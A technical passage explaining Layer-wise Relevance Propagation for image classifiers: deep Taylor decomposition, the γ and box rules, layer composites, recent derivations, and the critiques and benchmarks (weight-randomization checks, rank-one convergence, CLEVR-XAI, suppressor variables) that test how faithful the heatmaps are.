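A Taylor expansion of the whole network needs a root, an input at which the score is zero, and good roots are hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time instead. It treats the relevance of neuron $j$ as a function $R_j(a)$ of the activations $a_i$ that feed the neuron, picks a root $\tilde a$ of that function, and uses the first-order terms as messages:

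$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}(\tilde a)\,(a_i - \tilde a_i).$$

Montavon and colleagues want the heatmap to be conservative and to contain no negative relevance, and they call a heatmap with both properties consistent. If the score is zero, a consistent heatmap is zero everywhere, whereas a signed one could contain positive and negative relevances that cancel. Ruling out negative relevance assumes that the network detected no evidence against the class. Like conservation alone, consistency doesn't determine how much relevance each pixel receives, since an even split over all pixels also satisfies it.

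The derivation starts with a small network in which the output is the sum of a layer of ReLU neurons, all with biases of zero or less. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so their sum is zero only if every one of them is zero. That point is the only possible root. The derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1, so each ReLU neuron receives its own activation as relevance:

$$R_j(a) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Bigr), \qquad b_j \le 0.$$

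### Deriving the positive-weights rule

A neuron that is off has no relevance to pass on. For an active neuron, start at the actual activations $a$ and move along a straight line, $\tilde a = a - t\,v$, where $v$ is a direction still to be chosen. The line reaches a root when the neuron's pre-activation is zero:

$$\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j - t\sum_i v_i w_{ij} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{R_j}{\sum_h v_h w_{hj}}.$$

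While the neuron is active, the derivative of $R_j$ with respect to $a_i$ is the weight $w_{ij}$. The distance moved in input $i$ is $a_i - \tilde a_i = t\,v_i$. Multiplying the two gives the message:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i\, w_{ij}}{\sum_h v_h w_{hj}}\,R_j.$$

These messages sum to $R_j$ for any direction $v$ that leads to a root, so the choice of $v$ alone determines the propagation rule.

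If the inputs come from another ReLU layer, the root should not contain negative activations. Montavon and colleagues therefore lower only the inputs with positive weights and leave the others alone, so $v_i = a_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ otherwise. At $t = 1$ all the supporting inputs are zero, and the remaining terms and the bias cannot be positive. The neuron must have reached zero by then, so there is a root somewhere on the line. Writing $w_{ij}^+$ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, one gets the positive-weights rule, also called the $z^+$-rule:

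$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^+}\,R_j.$$

For non-negative inputs, this is the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which Bach and colleagues had stated without deriving.

Hidden neuron 1 of the two-input network has inputs 1 and 2, weights 2 and −0.5, and an activation of 1. The positive-weights rule keeps the second input at 2 and lowers the first to 0.5, which makes the pre-activation 2·0.5 − 0.5·2 = 0. Only the first input changes, so it gets all the neuron's relevance.

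### Rules for unbounded inputs and for pixels

The lowest layer of a network often has inputs that can be negative, and other directions suit it better. If the inputs can take any value, Montavon and colleagues choose the nearest root, which lies in the direction of steepest descent, $v_i = w_{ij}$. The result is the $w^2$-rule:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_h w_{hj}^2}\,R_j.$$

Because the formula contains no activations, a neuron with this rule divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image, and only the amount of relevance changes.

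Pixels have a smallest value $l_i \le 0$ and a largest value $h_i \ge 0$, so the possible images form a box. The box rule moves from the image towards the corner of the box where the neuron's pre-activation is lowest, with the smallest value for every pixel that has a positive weight and the largest value for every pixel that has a negative one. With $w_{ij}^-$ for the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise, the rule is

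$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_h \bigl(a_h w_{hj} - l_h w_{hj}^+ - h_h w_{hj}^-\bigr)}\,R_j.$$

The numerator equals $(a_i - l_i)w_{ij}^+ + (a_i - h_i)w_{ij}^-$, and neither term can be negative for a valid pixel. A dark pixel can therefore receive positive relevance if a bright pixel in its place would have lowered the neuron's activation. If dark pixels have the value zero, the plain rule would give that pixel no relevance.

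The directions lead to quite different divisions of hidden neuron 1's activation:

| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root | Share of input 1 | Share of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-weights | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| $w^2$ | (2, −0.5) | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Box, values from 0 to 4 | (1, −2) | (0.67, 2.67) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Plain | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |

The last row shows that the plain rule also fits the scheme. The supplement to the 2015 paper derives the rule this way, using the direction $v_i = a_i$, straight towards the origin. So only the ban on negative relevance, not the Taylor expansion, rules out the plain rule.

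### From one layer to many

Higher up in a deep network, a neuron's relevance is no longer just its activation. If the layer above, with neurons $k$, uses the positive-weights rule, neuron $j$ has the relevance

$$R_j = a_j\, c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+}\,R_k.$$

Montavon and colleagues argue that $c_j$ depends only weakly on the activations below and treat it as a constant. $R_j$ is then a ReLU neuron multiplied by a positive constant, which cancels from the fractions when one expands again. The same step can be repeated in each lower layer down to the input. This requires the positive-weights rule in every layer except the lowest, where the $w^2$-rule or the box rule can be used instead.

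To test the method, the researchers trained networks to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9, with a target output of 100 if the digit was present and 0 if it was not. The relevances from the deep Taylor rules were never negative and added up to the output, whereas expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large part of the output. The $w^2$-rule produced blurred heatmaps that did not line up well with the strokes, while the box rule's heatmaps covered the whole digit. The researchers also trained auxiliary networks to predict the relevances, which avoids treating $c_j$ as a constant, and got heatmaps of similar quality.

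On photographs, the main advantage was that one setting worked for both CaffeNet and the deeper GoogleNet. The αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ did well on CaffeNet but gave heatmaps that were too sparse on GoogleNet. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues also reports that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ was more stable on GoogleNet. But according to the supplement, the older rules, with well-chosen parameters, gave sharper heatmaps and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. These were judgements by eye, and the theory did not explain these advantages of the older rules.

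### What the choice of root leaves open

Later papers often cited deep Taylor decomposition as the theoretical foundation of LRP. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) found in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory supports far less than its users assumed.

Sixt and Landgraf also object to where the roots lie. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root is in the same piece as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region where the root must lie. This is because the factor $c_j$ stays constant only if no neuron further up switches on or off between the actual activations and the root, and the propagation rules do not ensure this. Requiring biases of zero or less does not help. If every bias is −1, the output and the gradient are both zero at the origin, so the origin is in a different linear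 piece from any input with a positive output.

They checked the roots in a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, using 1,000 random inputs. None of the four rules they tried always kept its roots in the right region. For one of them, the γ-rule with $\gamma = 1$ (described below), only 38.7 percent of the roots had the same gradient as the original input, and 13.85 percent gave the same network output, so the step to those roots could not account for any of the output. The network was small and untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about real classifiers. But one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, and deeper networks have many more linear pieces.

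Their second objection is that the theory barely limits the explanation. If the roots don't move when the input changes slightly, the relevances become the gradient multiplied by the distance to the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input, the noisy method that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on. If the roots do move with the input, the expansion in the next layer down must also include the derivative of the root's position, and the user can then obtain any explanation by choosing how the roots move.

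Much of this freedom exists even for a single neuron. If none of its weights is zero, the direction $v_i = p_i / w_{ij}$ divides its relevance in any chosen proportions $p_i$ that add up to 1. For an equal split of hidden neuron 1, the direction is (0.25, −1) and the root is (0.75, 3). This root has no negative activations, and both shares are positive and add up to the neuron's relevance, so it meets the same requirements as the root of the positive-weights rule. The $w^2$ root also has no negative activations and is slightly closer to the input than the positive-weights root (0.49 away instead of 0.5), so distance does not favour the positive-weights rule either. Montavon and colleagues restricted their search to one line because finding the nearest root within the allowed range can be difficult.

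Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory. Smooth activation functions would allow roots anywhere, but each further layer would then add higher-order derivatives. A defender can still argue that the derivation was always approximate, since the 2015 paper openly treats $c_j$ as constant, and that a rule may work well without a proof. That is a fair defence of the rules, but it means that the evidence for trusting them has to come from tests rather than theory. The positive-weights rule does badly in some tests because its heatmaps hardly react to the weights of the upper layers.

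### The γ-rule

The plain rule gives noisy heatmaps in deep networks, and the positive-weights rule hides all evidence against the class. In 2019 Grégoire Montavon and colleagues published an overview of LRP with a rule that lies between them. The γ-rule increases every positive weight by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ before it divides the relevance:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_h a_h\,(w_{hj} + \gamma w_{hj}^+)}\,R_j, \qquad \gamma \ge 0.$$

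With $\gamma = 0$ it is the plain rule, and as $\gamma$ grows without bound it turns into the positive-weights rule. In the two-input network, with the plain rule at the output and the γ-rule below, input 2 overtakes input 1 at a fairly small $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Relevance of input 1 | Relevance of input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain rule) | 4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3.55 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| unlimited (positive-weights rule) | 3 | 4 |

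The γ-rule also limits how large messages can become, which the plain rule does not. Let $P$ be the sum of a neuron's positive contributions and $N$ the total size of its negative ones. Without a bias, an active neuron has $P > N$, so the denominator $(1+\gamma)P - N$ is greater than $\gamma P$. The total size of the negative messages is therefore less than $1/\gamma$ times the neuron's relevance.

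This removes the jump that occurs when a neuron is about to switch off. In the earlier example, where input 2 is 3.98, setting $\gamma = 1$ shrinks hidden neuron 1's messages from 6 and −5.97 to about 0.06 and −0.03, without the loss of relevance that the ε-rule causes.

### Composites

Most people who use LRP on image classifiers now choose a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. They usually keep the plain rule for the upper layers, because applying it throughout the network tends to give noisy results, as *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes.

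The 2019 overview recommends a different rule for each part of a typical network. In the top layers, relatively few neurons represent many classes, so a single neuron often carries evidence for several. The overview recommends the plain rule there because it stays close to what the network computes. In the middle layers, the ε-rule filters out small and contradictory contributions. In the lower layers, the γ-rule spreads relevance over a whole feature instead of picking out single pixels, which makes the heatmap easier for people to read. Nyiri and Gibaru give the same reason for this last choice, saying that the explanation needs to be smoother in the lower layers because they are close to the picture a person will see.

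Unlike the argument for the top layers, which is about accuracy, the argument for the lower layers is about the viewer. Sixt and Landgraf call the reasons vague and quote the overview's advice to ask the user "what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". A user who follows this advice may pick the rules that produce the expected picture, and so may not discover that a classifier relies on something unexpected, such as a copyright tag.

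Published composites differ in detail. Maximilian Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed one in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, describes that composite and a variant that adds a flat rule in the lowest layers to divide relevance equally. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used a composite to look for flaws in image classifiers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compared single rules with mixtures on a network that answers questions about pictures.

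| Composite | Near the output | Middle | Near the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 overview | Plain | ε | γ |
| Kohlbrenner and colleagues | Plain, in fully connected layers | αβ, in convolutional layers | αβ or flat |
| *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* | ε | γ | Box |
| *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* | ε, in the last three or all fully connected layers | αβ with α = 1, β = 0 | αβ with α = 1, β = 0 |

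According to Sixt and Landgraf, Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that their composite corrected one fault of the positive-weights rule, so that the heatmap now changed when the user asked about a different class. The improvement is limited because the positive-weights rule still determines the pattern within the convolutional layers. If the last convolutional layer is a grid of 8 by 8 cells, the plain rule above it can only strengthen or weaken parts of that pattern, cell by cell. Sixt and Landgraf add that the improvement depends on convolutional networks mixing little information between distant parts of an image.

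Composites suit image classifiers because these networks have distinct kinds of layers. For convolutional networks that classify text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports good results from the ε-rule with a small $\varepsilon$, which keeps negative relevance visible.

### Merging normalisation layers first

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation, a step that stabilises training. After training it is a fixed linear operation. It subtracts a constant $m$ from a neuron's pre-activation $z$, divides by a constant $s$, multiplies by a learned factor $g$ and adds a learned shift $d$:

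$$y = g\,\frac{z - m}{s} + d.$$

One can therefore merge the step into the weights and bias of the layer before it without changing any output:

$$w'_{ij} = \frac{g}{s}\,w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = \frac{g}{s}\,(b_j - m) + d.$$

Merging matters because most propagation rules treat positive and negative contributions differently, and the normalisation step can reverse their signs. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 6 and −4 and no bias, so $z = 2$, and the normalisation step has $g/s = -1$, $m = 3$ and $d = 0$. Then $y = -(2 - 3) = 1$, and the ReLU that follows is active. If relevance passes through the normalisation step unchanged and the positive-weights rule then uses the original weights, the first input receives all the relevance, even though it lowered $y$. After merging, the contributions are −6 and 4 with a bias of 3, and the rule assigns more relevance to the second input, which raised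 $y$.

The shift also causes a problem because it acts as a bias, so a separate normalisation layer can absorb relevance that never reaches the inputs. The plain rule with biases in the denominator gives the same result whether the normalisation layer is separate or merged into a neighbouring layer, as long as the rule is also applied to the normalisation step. This is because the rule equals gradient × input, and merging doesn't change the function the network computes. The other rules don't guarantee the same result.

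The LRP group calls this preparation canonization. The project page of Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin lists a 2023 paper by Frederik Pahde and colleagues that combines it with an automated search for rule settings. The page also lists the group's software, including Zennit for PyTorch, which applies composites and merges normalisation layers automatically, and iNNvestigate for Keras, which offers ready-made combinations of rules. Such packages matter because, according to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, having to apply different rules to different layers makes LRP harder to implement than simpler methods.

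### New derivations in 2025 and 2026

Choosing a composite still involves several parameters and a good deal of judgement. Three recent proposals are meant to reduce these choices or explain where the rules come from. Relative LRP uses a single rule by definition, while the other two derive families of rules.

Nyiri and Gibaru designed relative LRP in 2025 to avoid small denominators without adding a parameter. Instead of dividing by the neuron's pre-activation, they divide by the number of its inputs, $M_j$. For fully connected layers the message is

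$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{M_j}\,R_j.$$

A neuron near zero now passes on very little, so the messages cannot grow without bound. Small denominators remain only at skip connections, where a network adds a layer's input to its output.

The method conserves relevance only up to a factor, which distorts the result. Without biases, a neuron's messages add up to $z_j/M_j$ times its relevance, so strongly active neurons gain influence over weakly active ones in every layer. In the two-input network, the output neuron starts with 7 and sends 10.5 and 14 to the hidden neurons, and the inputs end up with 3.5 and 15.75. The plain rule gave them 4 and 3. Rescaling the total to 7 would still leave input 2 with more than four times the relevance of input 1, although input 1 contributes more to the output, which is $4x_1 + 1.5x_2$ around this point. These numbers are therefore not shares of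 the prediction, even if the method produces better heatmaps than other LRP rules, as Nyiri and Gibaru argue.

*Playing the network backward* describes the backward pass as a game between two players. Play starts at the output neuron and moves down one layer per round. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or moves to one of the neuron's inputs. Moving along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. Each input's value is the total weight of the games that arrive there on the first player's turn minus the total weight of those that arrive on the opponent's turn. If both players play optimally, this value is the gradient.

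In a second version of the game, the players also get a bonus for spreading their moves over several inputs, and a temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. Among contributions of the same sign, the best strategy is to choose each input with probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, these probabilities are the fractions used in the αβ-rule, for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Deep Taylor decomposition had derived only the case $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

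The game supplies what the Taylor argument lacked, and it needs no root points, so the objections of Sixt and Landgraf do not apply to it. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must still be chosen, and the game adds further choices. One is the temperature. For two contributions of 3 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 75 and 25 percent, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 90 and 10 percent. Another is whether players avoid risk, which reduces the relevance that passes through neurons whose values are uncertain. A risk-averse variant of the αβ-rule located objects better than all the other methods tested on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. However, the researchers chose some of its settings using the same localisation score, so the result is better evidence that the family of rules is flexible than that this variant describes the network most accurately.

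Gibaru and Nyiri use optimal transport to describe each rule as the flow of relevance that best matches a reference, which the user has to choose. They also let $\alpha$ vary between neurons. In one version, $\alpha$ is the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and $\beta$ is $1 - \alpha$. The two hidden neurons of the worked example have activations of 1 and 2, so $\alpha$ is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. Hidden neuron 1 splits its relevance of 3 equally between the inputs, hidden neuron 2 sends all of its 4 to input 2, and the inputs get 1.5 and 5.5. Input 2 receives positive relevance from hidden neuron 1 even though input 2 lowered that neuron's activation, which is the known drawback of a positive $\beta$.

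Gibaru and Nyiri tested the rules on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. On VGG-16, all the rules conserved the output up to rounding error once the relevance assigned to biases was counted, so conservation did not distinguish them. They differed in the signs of their heatmaps, in how much relevance went to the biases, and in how well they located objects. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, hidden neurons can have negative activations, which breaks an assumption behind the positive-weights rule. That rule lost part of the output, while the version with varying $\alpha$ conserved it and did best in a perturbation test.

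Another rule from the same paper, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, keeps the conservation constraint but compares the relevance on each connection with the forward signal on that connection, instead of comparing the fractions at each neuron. With this change, the heatmaps on VGG-16 followed the edges and textures that the lower layers detect.

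## Tests by weight randomization and known answers, 2018–2026

The perturbation tests that supported LRP in its first years change the input but not the network. From 2018, researchers added two other kinds of test. Some replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and checked whether the heatmap changed. Others built data for which they knew in advance what the heatmap should show. The two kinds of test can give conflicting results. For example, the positive-weights rule, which passes on only positive contributions, fails the randomization test but did best in one of the largest tests with known answers.

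### Replacing trained weights with random ones

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a heatmap that stays the same when the weights become random can't explain what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps in three ways. First, they computed a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the top layer's weights with random values and computed the heatmap again. They then randomized the lower layers too, block by block, until all the weights were random. Second, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. Third, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network to more than 95 percent accuracy on the shuffled data, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

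The networks were Inception v3 and several smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. The test covered gradient maps, two methods that average over noisy copies of the image, gradient × input, integrated gradients, and three further methods:

- Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients
- guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back
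- Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the other two.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network.

Adebayo and colleagues' result for gradient × input also applies to LRP's plain rule in ReLU networks, where the two methods are the same, though they did not test LRP itself. When the signs were kept, the pixel rankings before and after randomization became unrelated almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When absolute values were used, the heatmaps stayed similar, and the shape of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomized. This happens because the method multiplies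 by the input. If a digit's background consists of zeros, the product there is zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's outline always appears. Someone judging the heatmap by eye may mistake that outline for evidence about the network.

### Why the positive-weights rule loses the upper layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the weight-randomization test to LRP. On VGG-16, heatmaps from the positive-weights rule stayed nearly the same even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. They attributed this to a property of matrix products.

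Passing relevance down one layer multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the fraction that upper neuron $j$ hands to lower neuron $i$. Under the positive-weights rule no entry is negative, and without biases each column adds up to 1. Here is such a matrix, and the result of passing through two, three and six identical layers:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.56\\ 0.28 & 0.44\end{pmatrix},\quad M^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.688 & 0.624\\ 0.312 & 0.376\end{pmatrix},\quad M^6 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.668 & 0.664\\ 0.332 & 0.336\end{pmatrix}.$$

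Suppose the two upper neurons stand for "cat" and "dog". The first column of the product is then the heatmap for "cat" and the second is the heatmap for "dog". After one layer the heatmaps differ clearly, with relevance split 80 to 20 for "cat" and 40 to 60 for "dog". After six layers they are almost identical. Each further layer replaces the columns with weighted averages of the previous ones, so they can only move closer together. In the limit the product has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single column. The heatmap then has the same proportions whatever relevances enter at the top, and the upper layers can change only its total.

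Sixt and colleagues prove this for infinite sequences of non-negative matrices that approach a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. The second condition excludes cases like the earlier two-input network, where the positive-weights rule sends all of hidden neuron 1's relevance to input 1 and all of hidden neuron 2's to input 2. The columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal and never mix. Convolutional layers fall between these two cases because they mix distant parts of the image slowly.

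Real networks have a limited number of layers, so how far the columns converge has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues used 200 images on each of three networks: VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They passed two sets of random relevances down from an upper layer and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if the proportions are identical. Of the modified backward passes they tested, only the plain rule and DeepLIFT clearly avoided convergence. Most of the others reached a similarity of at least 0.99. In the small network, the median for the positive-weights rule was above 0.999999.

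The effect is visible in single heatmaps too. For one photograph, the positive-weights rule gave practically the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". The choice of class enters the backward pass only through the relevances at the top, and their influence disappears. The heatmaps still vary from image to image, because the fractions depend on the activations.

The results for the other LRP rules are as follows:

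| Rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Plain rule | Does not converge |
| α = 1, β = 0 (positive-weights rule) | Converges fastest |
| α = 2, β = −1 | Converges, despite negative fractions |
| α = 5, β = −4 | Converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Composite of plain and αβ-rules | Converges only in the convolutional layers |

With still larger values of α, the heatmaps stop converging but become noisy. The ε-rule with a small $\varepsilon$ should behave like the plain rule. The theorem doesn't cover the γ-rule with a finite γ, which also allows negative fractions.

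With negative fractions, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but it can still happen. Under the plain rule, the hidden neurons of the two-input network pass on relevance in the fractions (2, −1) and (−0.5, 1.5). Two layers with these fractions give (4.5, −3.5) and (−1.75, 2.75), so the two heatmaps have opposite signs at each input and are easy to tell apart. But after many such layers, the heatmaps would approach exact opposites up to scale, and the product would again approach rank one.

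How much a composite helps depends on the architecture. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, where the plain rule keeps the classes distinct, but ResNet-50 has only one. ResNet-50's last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix most of the image. Sixt and colleagues still found substantial convergence in ResNet-50.

Guided backpropagation needs a different explanation because its backward pass is not a product of non-negative matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes one based on how well the heatmap aligns with the input. This explanation relies on milder assumptions than the rank-one argument and also covers LRP.

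### The reply from LRP's inventors

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended the methods that had failed the randomization test. Five of the six authors had co-written the original LRP paper. They began by showing that two tests on the same classifiers gave contradictory results. In the first, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies, one after another, and averaged the effect over 1,000 ImageNet images. Several LRP variants and guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in this test, but worse than them in the randomization test.

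One cause is the way the test measures similarity. The usual measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two heatmaps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the two heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that simply printed new random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may come from the noise itself. Binder and colleagues show that rank correlation and squared differences have the same weakness.

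Their next argument is that random weights at the top leave the activations below untouched. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make use of it, trained or random, so a correct heatmap shows nothing there in either case. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Take two groups of activations of equal number, with every activation in the first at least $K$ times as large as any in the second, and give all of them random weights. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group matches or exceeds it is at most

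$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan K}{\pi}.$$

For $K = 5$ this is about 6 percent. The strongest regions of the image will usually dominate the heatmap before and after randomization.

Finally, the randomized network may still behave much like the original. Binder and colleagues randomized a layer near the top of ResNet-34, and the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores because a skip connection carried the signal around the random layer. The LRP heatmap also barely changed. When they separated the relevance by route, the part from the skip connection was nearly constant, while the rest had changed a lot. A correct explanation should behave this way if the network's output has changed little.

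Other researchers found that the outcome depends on details of the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and the gradient passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that randomizing the weights changed the results of every method that leaves the gradient computation unmodified, which is consistent with the findings of Sixt and colleagues.

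Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should change when the network's behaviour does. But they object to ranking methods by how much the heatmap changes, and would use the randomization test only to check whether it changes at all. Their objection is convincing because pure noise would rank near the top.

The reply does not address the rank-one argument. Comparing the heatmaps for "cat" and "spaniel" involves no change to the weights or activations, so surviving activations cannot explain why the heatmaps are similar. Some similarity is to be expected because two classes may share many features, but the experiment with random relevances shows that the pattern barely depends on what enters at the top, whichever features the classes share. The good results in the blurring test are consistent with this. In a photograph with one main object, a heatmap of whatever the lower layers respond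 to will mark that object for any class, and blurring it will lower the score. The positive-weights rule can thus help to find the object, but it is a poor guide to why the network scored one class above another.

### Questions about rendered scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests heatmaps without altering the image or the network. Its benchmark uses 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. Each picture comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". The program that generates the picture also records which pixels belong to the sphere, and a good heatmap should put most of its relevance there. The network under study answered 98.2 percent of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparison or spatial relations, and the relevant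 objects for these can be defined in several ways.

The main score, relevance mass accuracy, is the relevance on the target object divided by the relevance in the whole picture. On the simple questions the averages were:

| Method | Relevance mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0, with the box rule for pixels | 0.85 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
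| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.60 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.49 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 |

Using the ε-rule in every layer worked very poorly. A composite that used it in the last three layers did about as well as the best setting or slightly worse, and extending it to all fully connected layers made the results worse. When the network was extremely confident of its answer, the best LRP setting's score rose to 0.90.

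This result is compatible with that of Sixt and colleagues, even though the best-scoring rule is the one whose heatmaps don't depend on the class. The question enters the network halfway up and changes the activations, which determine the fractions. A different question therefore leads to a different heatmap even if the relevances at the top have no influence. The benchmark also evaluates heatmaps only for the answer the network gave. Comparing the heatmaps for "metal" and "rubber", with the picture and question unchanged, would be closer to testing the failure that Sixt and colleagues describe.

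The researchers, who include LRP co-inventor Wojciech Samek, chose the best settings for every method on the same questions they used for the comparison. This treated the methods equally but favoured those with many settings, and a user without an answer key could not do the same. Changing one setting, the baseline, from the average colour to a black image lowered integrated gradients' score from 0.71 to 0.27. Gradient × input may have scored lower because the grey background was not coded as zero.

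The score also requires a single non-negative number per pixel, and the best results came from squaring the relevances of the three colour channels and adding the squares. Squaring gives more weight to large relevances. If an object has one pixel with a relevance of 3 and the background has one with a relevance of 1, squaring raises the object's share from 75 to 90 percent. A high score is good evidence that the strongest relevance lies on the right object, but it doesn't confirm the size or sign of the shares.

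The benchmark assumes that the network uses the target object to answer. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only questions about colour, whose answers can come only from that object. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02.

### Features that only cancel noise

In the rendered scenes, anything off the target object counts as an error. Other data contain features that have no relation to the target and still deserve relevance. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records the noise alone:

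$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The target depends only on the signal $s$, which is independent of $n$, so the second sensor, $x_2$, is useless by itself for predicting the target. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals the signal exactly, so a well-trained model will use both sensors. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

With a signal of 2 and noise of 3, the inputs are (5, 3), the output is 2, and the plain rule gives relevances of 5 and −3. Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and integrated gradients from zero give the same values because the model is linear. The −3 correctly describes the model, since the output would be 5 instead of 2 without the second input. But it doesn't describe the data. Similarly, a brain region's high relevance in a disease classifier doesn't show that the region is involved in the disease.

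The αβ-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives (2, 0), but it avoids the problem only because of this particular noise value. If the noise is −3, the inputs are (−1, −3) and the contributions are −1 and 3. The output is still 2, but the rule assigns all of it to the suppressor.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. In 2022 Rick Wilming, Haufe and colleagues, including LRP co-inventor Klaus-Robert Müller, built a benchmark to test for it. Their data contain a pattern that depends on the class and a distractor that doesn't, and all the statistical relations are linear and known. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Most of the methods they tested, which included LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, could not distinguish important features from suppressors. The result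 is a valid warning to anyone who wants to learn about the data, but it is a weaker criticism of LRP's account of the model, because assigning no relevance to the suppressor would hide a feature the model uses.

One remedy is to bring in the data. Kindermans, Müller and others proposed PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate how the inputs of a neuron vary with its output. For a neuron with weights $w$, Sixt and colleagues give the pattern as

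$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x)\,w}{w^{\top}\operatorname{cov}(x)\,w},$$

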